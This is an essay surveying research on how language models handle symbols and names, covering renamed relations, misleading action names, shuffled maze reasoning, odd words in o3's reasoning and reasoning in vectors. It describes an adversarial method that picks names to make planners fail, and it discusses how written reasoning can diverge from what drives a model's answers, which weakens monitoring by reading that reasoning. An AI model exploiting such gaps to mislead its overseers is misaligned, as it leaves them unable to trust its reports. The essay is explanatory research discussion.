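In 2023, ChatGPT's performance on a reasoning test depended partly on the names it was given. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) tested it on a knowledge graph, a set of facts about how things are related, after replacing the names of the relations. ChatGPT did better when the new names were short codes such as "r1" than when they were random letters. In one case it interpreted ntoea(Alina) as "Alina is not outgoing" and yufevh(Emilia, Philipp) as a friendship, although neither string suggests those meanings.

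Language models may do worse on random strings partly because of how they split text into pieces, called tokens. A common word is often a single token, whereas a string like "ckxovsaq" is split into several, which the model has to keep together as one name. A lower score on random strings therefore doesn't measure only how much a model depends on meaning.

Conversely, models can supply missing names. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) had them suggest names for unnamed predicates in small sets of logical rules, with promising results. The rules were hand-written examples, so we don't yet know how well this works in a large ontology.

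### Words that get in the way

Misleading words can hurt a model's performance more than meaningless ones. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers, on Blocksworld with fifteen different sets of replacement names. It solved 96% of the problems with the original names, but between 5% and 47% with replacement names, depending on the set. It did worst when the replacements were words that are already related, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest", and better when they were unrelated.

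The model seems to bring in the ordinary senses of the words, as Wilks thought people do with symbols they read as English. Those senses are harder to set aside in favor of the puzzle's rules when the words form a coherent story about gardening than when they form no story.

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the model's activations when it wrote the word for each action, to find out how it overcomes the names. When two words meant the same action in different versions of the puzzle (say, "attack" and "illuminate" for picking up), their vectors became more alike as the model reasoned, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Vectors for different actions remained less alike.

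The researchers then averaged the late vectors for each action over all the sets of names, to cancel out anything specific to a word like "attack". They added these averages to the activations early in new attempts. Accuracy rose more than with random vectors, by up to ten percentage points, though the average gain was small. In the early layers even random vectors helped, perhaps because they blurred the words' misleading meanings.

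In another test they replaced the activations for the names altogether. The model did better with the right average for each action than with the averages shuffled among the actions. This is evidence that the vectors encode the actions' roles, but it isn't conclusive, because the model was still reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced all the actions.

After several thousand tokens, a vector for the word "attack" partly represents picking up a block. This meaning comes from the rules in the prompt and the model's processing of them, and it conflicts with the word's English meaning. The conflict counts against the dependence claim, at least in its strong form, which requires each symbol to mean the same as the word it looks like. A defender could still point out that the model read the rules in English.

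Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to choose names that would make other models fail. One task was to fetch a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded this often when it had to produce the whole plan at once:

| Names in the task | Plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% |
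| Random English words | 73% |
| Chosen by the small model before training | 63% |
| Chosen by the small model after training | 14% |

A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed task was still solvable. The trained model's names also lowered other models' scores, including that of OpenAI's o4-mini, which fell from 93% to 16% on this task.

On a similar task, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each strange name stood for. It recovered the function of most of them, even with names that usually made its plans fail. When they rewrote the task using the model's own translations, it planned well again. The model could translate the names correctly but didn't use that ability well while planning. So even when a model translates symbols accurately, it may not have been using those translations when it acted.

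### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this usually makes the answers better. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps help because of their content, using steps that had nothing to do with the problem.

They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one that looks closest to completing a short route. One step looks like this:

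```
create 3 4 c5 c2
```

It adds the square at (3, 4) to the list and records that the square is five moves from the start and an estimated two from the goal. Because every step has an exact meaning, a program can check whether a whole piece of reasoning is valid, which is very hard to do for pages of English.

One model learned from 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. A second also had the correct A* steps for each maze. A third had the same mazes and solutions, but the researchers had shuffled the reasoning, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. They tested all three on new mazes of the same kind and on cave-like mazes with loops:

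| Training data | Solved, familiar kind of maze | Solved, cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct reasoning and solutions | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's reasoning and solutions | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The third model never produced a valid search of the maze. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it solved 99.5% of the familiar mazes but still produced no valid reasoning. The model with correct reasoning solved 89.6%. Shuffled reasoning also gave better results when both kinds of model were trained on more open mazes.

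Even the second model's reasoning did not always predict whether its answers were correct. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct solutions followed a fully valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues treat anything short of 100% as a sign that reasoning and answers are only loosely connected, which seems too strict when one bad step invalidates a search. Stronger evidence comes from mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, where only about half of a similar model's correct solutions followed valid reasoning.

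It isn't clear why irrelevant steps help. They may give the model more time, since a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to use a row of dots in place of reasoning to solve some problems they can't solve by answering at once. A model's activations can hold work on the right maze while its text describes the wrong one. The shuffled steps could also teach a model which squares are next to each other, because they are correct searches of other mazes.

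Consistency seems to matter too. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the reasoning, the model at first did worse than with none shuffled, but it recovered as the shuffled share grew. Reasoning that is never relevant may therefore be better than reasoning that is only sometimes relevant.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the sequence that a model produces, from "reasoning text", the same sequence as a person understands it in English. On this account, the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and can do so whether or not the English describes the computation. *Position* (2025), from the same group as the maze experiments, goes further and argues that people should stop calling these tokens thoughts.

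Small models trained on mazes may be a poor guide to large ones. Sean Goedecke raises a similar objection on his blog to a different study, whose model had 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). He argues that reasoning appears only in models with enough capacity, and he doubts that results from tiny models carry over to those with billions of parameters. The maze models are larger, at about 380 million parameters, but still small by current standards. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, an existing model with about 8 billion parameters, on the same kinds of data and found largely consistent results.

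That partly answers the objection about size, but the training was different as well. The maze models learned to imitate irrelevant steps because the researchers gave them nothing else to imitate. A large model trained by reinforcement learning produces its own steps, and training favours steps that lead to correct answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The written mathematics probably contributed more than extra time. The maze results show that reasoning can help without being relevant, but Valmeekam and colleagues say they don't rule out that it can have a meaning people could read.

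### Ordinary words in odd places

Reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between words and their meanings even when no one shuffles the data. If training rewards only the final answer, the reward does not require the words before it to keep their dictionary meanings.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published passages of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model. Ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared repeatedly in places where they make no sense to an English speaker. Readers can guess what some of these uses mean from context, but nobody has shown that the words have a consistent meaning particular to the model. They might also be filler, or habits that training happened to reinforce because they appeared before correct answers.

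If "disclaim" has a private sense such as "set this option aside", it should appear mainly where the model drops an option, and replacing it with that phrase should leave the rest of the reasoning mostly unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues tested glosses this way by replacing a new word with a description of it. If any other word, or a dot, works just as well, "disclaim" was probably filler.

A milder shift in a model's wording is easier to measure. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made a strong model use connecting phrases such as "That is" and "This gives" less often than a weaker model did. A modified form of training kept the strong model's use of these phrases near the weaker model's rate, and the resulting reasoning was also easier for the weaker model to predict. So this drift in vocabulary isn't inevitable, though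 text that the weaker model can predict may still not describe what the strong model is doing.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model doesn't have to write its reasoning in words. Normally a language model turns its last hidden state, the vector its final layer outputs, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, and the vector for that token becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which uses the last hidden state itself as the next input, without picking a token. After several such steps, the model goes back to writing words.

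Suppose a model searching for a route comes to a fork and gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. If it writes "left", the next input is the vector for "left" alone. With Coconut, the next input can represent both options. Hao and colleagues found that the vectors could encode several possible next steps, which let the model explore them in parallel before committing to one.

Reasoning in vectors instead of words helps with some problems but not others. Using the Coconut method, which reasons in vectors, GPT-2 solved 97% of a set of logic problems that need a lot of search, compared with 77.5% using written reasoning. On primary-school arithmetic, it solved about 34% with Coconut and 43% with written reasoning. To explain Coconut's advantage on search problems, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a two-layer transformer can use such vectors to follow many routes through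 a network of connections at once.

Another method, CODI, trains a model to reach the right answer through vectors and to match, at certain points, the hidden states it has when it writes out its reasoning, according to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). CODI's developers reported in 2025 that it did as well as written reasoning on primary-school arithmetic, at the scale of GPT-2. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studies models with up to about 4 billion parameters, so the doubt about small models applies to this research too.

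Nobody can read a Coconut vector by looking at its numbers, but researchers can decode one simply by applying the step that the model skipped and seeing which tokens the vector would have made likely. Hao and colleagues did this for a problem that required 3 × 3 × 60. The first vector favoured tokens such as "180" and "9", which are the first results of two ways of doing the calculation, starting with 3 × 60 or with 3 × 3. Researchers could also often read intermediate results from CODI's vectors.

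Arithmetic is relatively easy to decode because an intermediate result is often a single token. A step in a legal argument would take many tokens, so reading it would require something like the decoders that describe an activation in whole sentences. As in the Othello experiments, interventions are better evidence than decoding, but the results here are less encouraging. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that Coconut's answers changed little when researchers altered its vectors, and argues that the vectors act more like placeholders than steps of reasoning. If so, even a vector correctly decoded as "180" might have had little effect on the answer.

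### What reading can establish

Whether people can read what a model produces is a separate question from whether they can find out what it represents. The maze model's steps are readable, but they describe a maze that has nothing to do with its answer. A Coconut vector is unreadable, but researchers may be able to recover its content. A misleading word can also have a vector whose meaning is recoverable, as when QwQ-32B writes "attack" and the vector behind the word stands for picking up a block.

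The understanding claim holds that people need natural language to know what a system represents. The readable but irrelevant steps don't refute it, because it doesn't imply that every sentence a system produces shows what the system represents. But the result rules out an appealing argument for the claim, that a system becomes understandable once it works in words.

Kharlapenko and colleagues' experiment bears on the claim more directly. They knew which vectors to compare because they knew each action's place in the rules, and they could have specified that place in gensyms. "Picking up" is a convenient name for the action that requires G0041, G0042 and G0043 and brings about G0044. Someone who had only the gensym version could run the same comparisons and interventions, and could predict when the model would use the action. They wouldn't know that the puzzle was about blocks, but Blocksworld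 contains no real blocks, so there is little to know about the puzzle beyond its rules. A symbol for a heart attack in a patient's record is different, because the rules are a small part of what a doctor needs to know.

For people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, the main risk is accepting a fluent explanation without checking it. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend checking the answers instead. This works for mazes, because a short program can follow a path and check whether it hits a wall. But people sometimes read the reasoning because they can't check the answer, for example when a model recommends a policy whose effects will take ten years to appear. They can still edit the reasoning and let the model continue. If it makes the same recommendation after they reverse its main stated reason, that was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.
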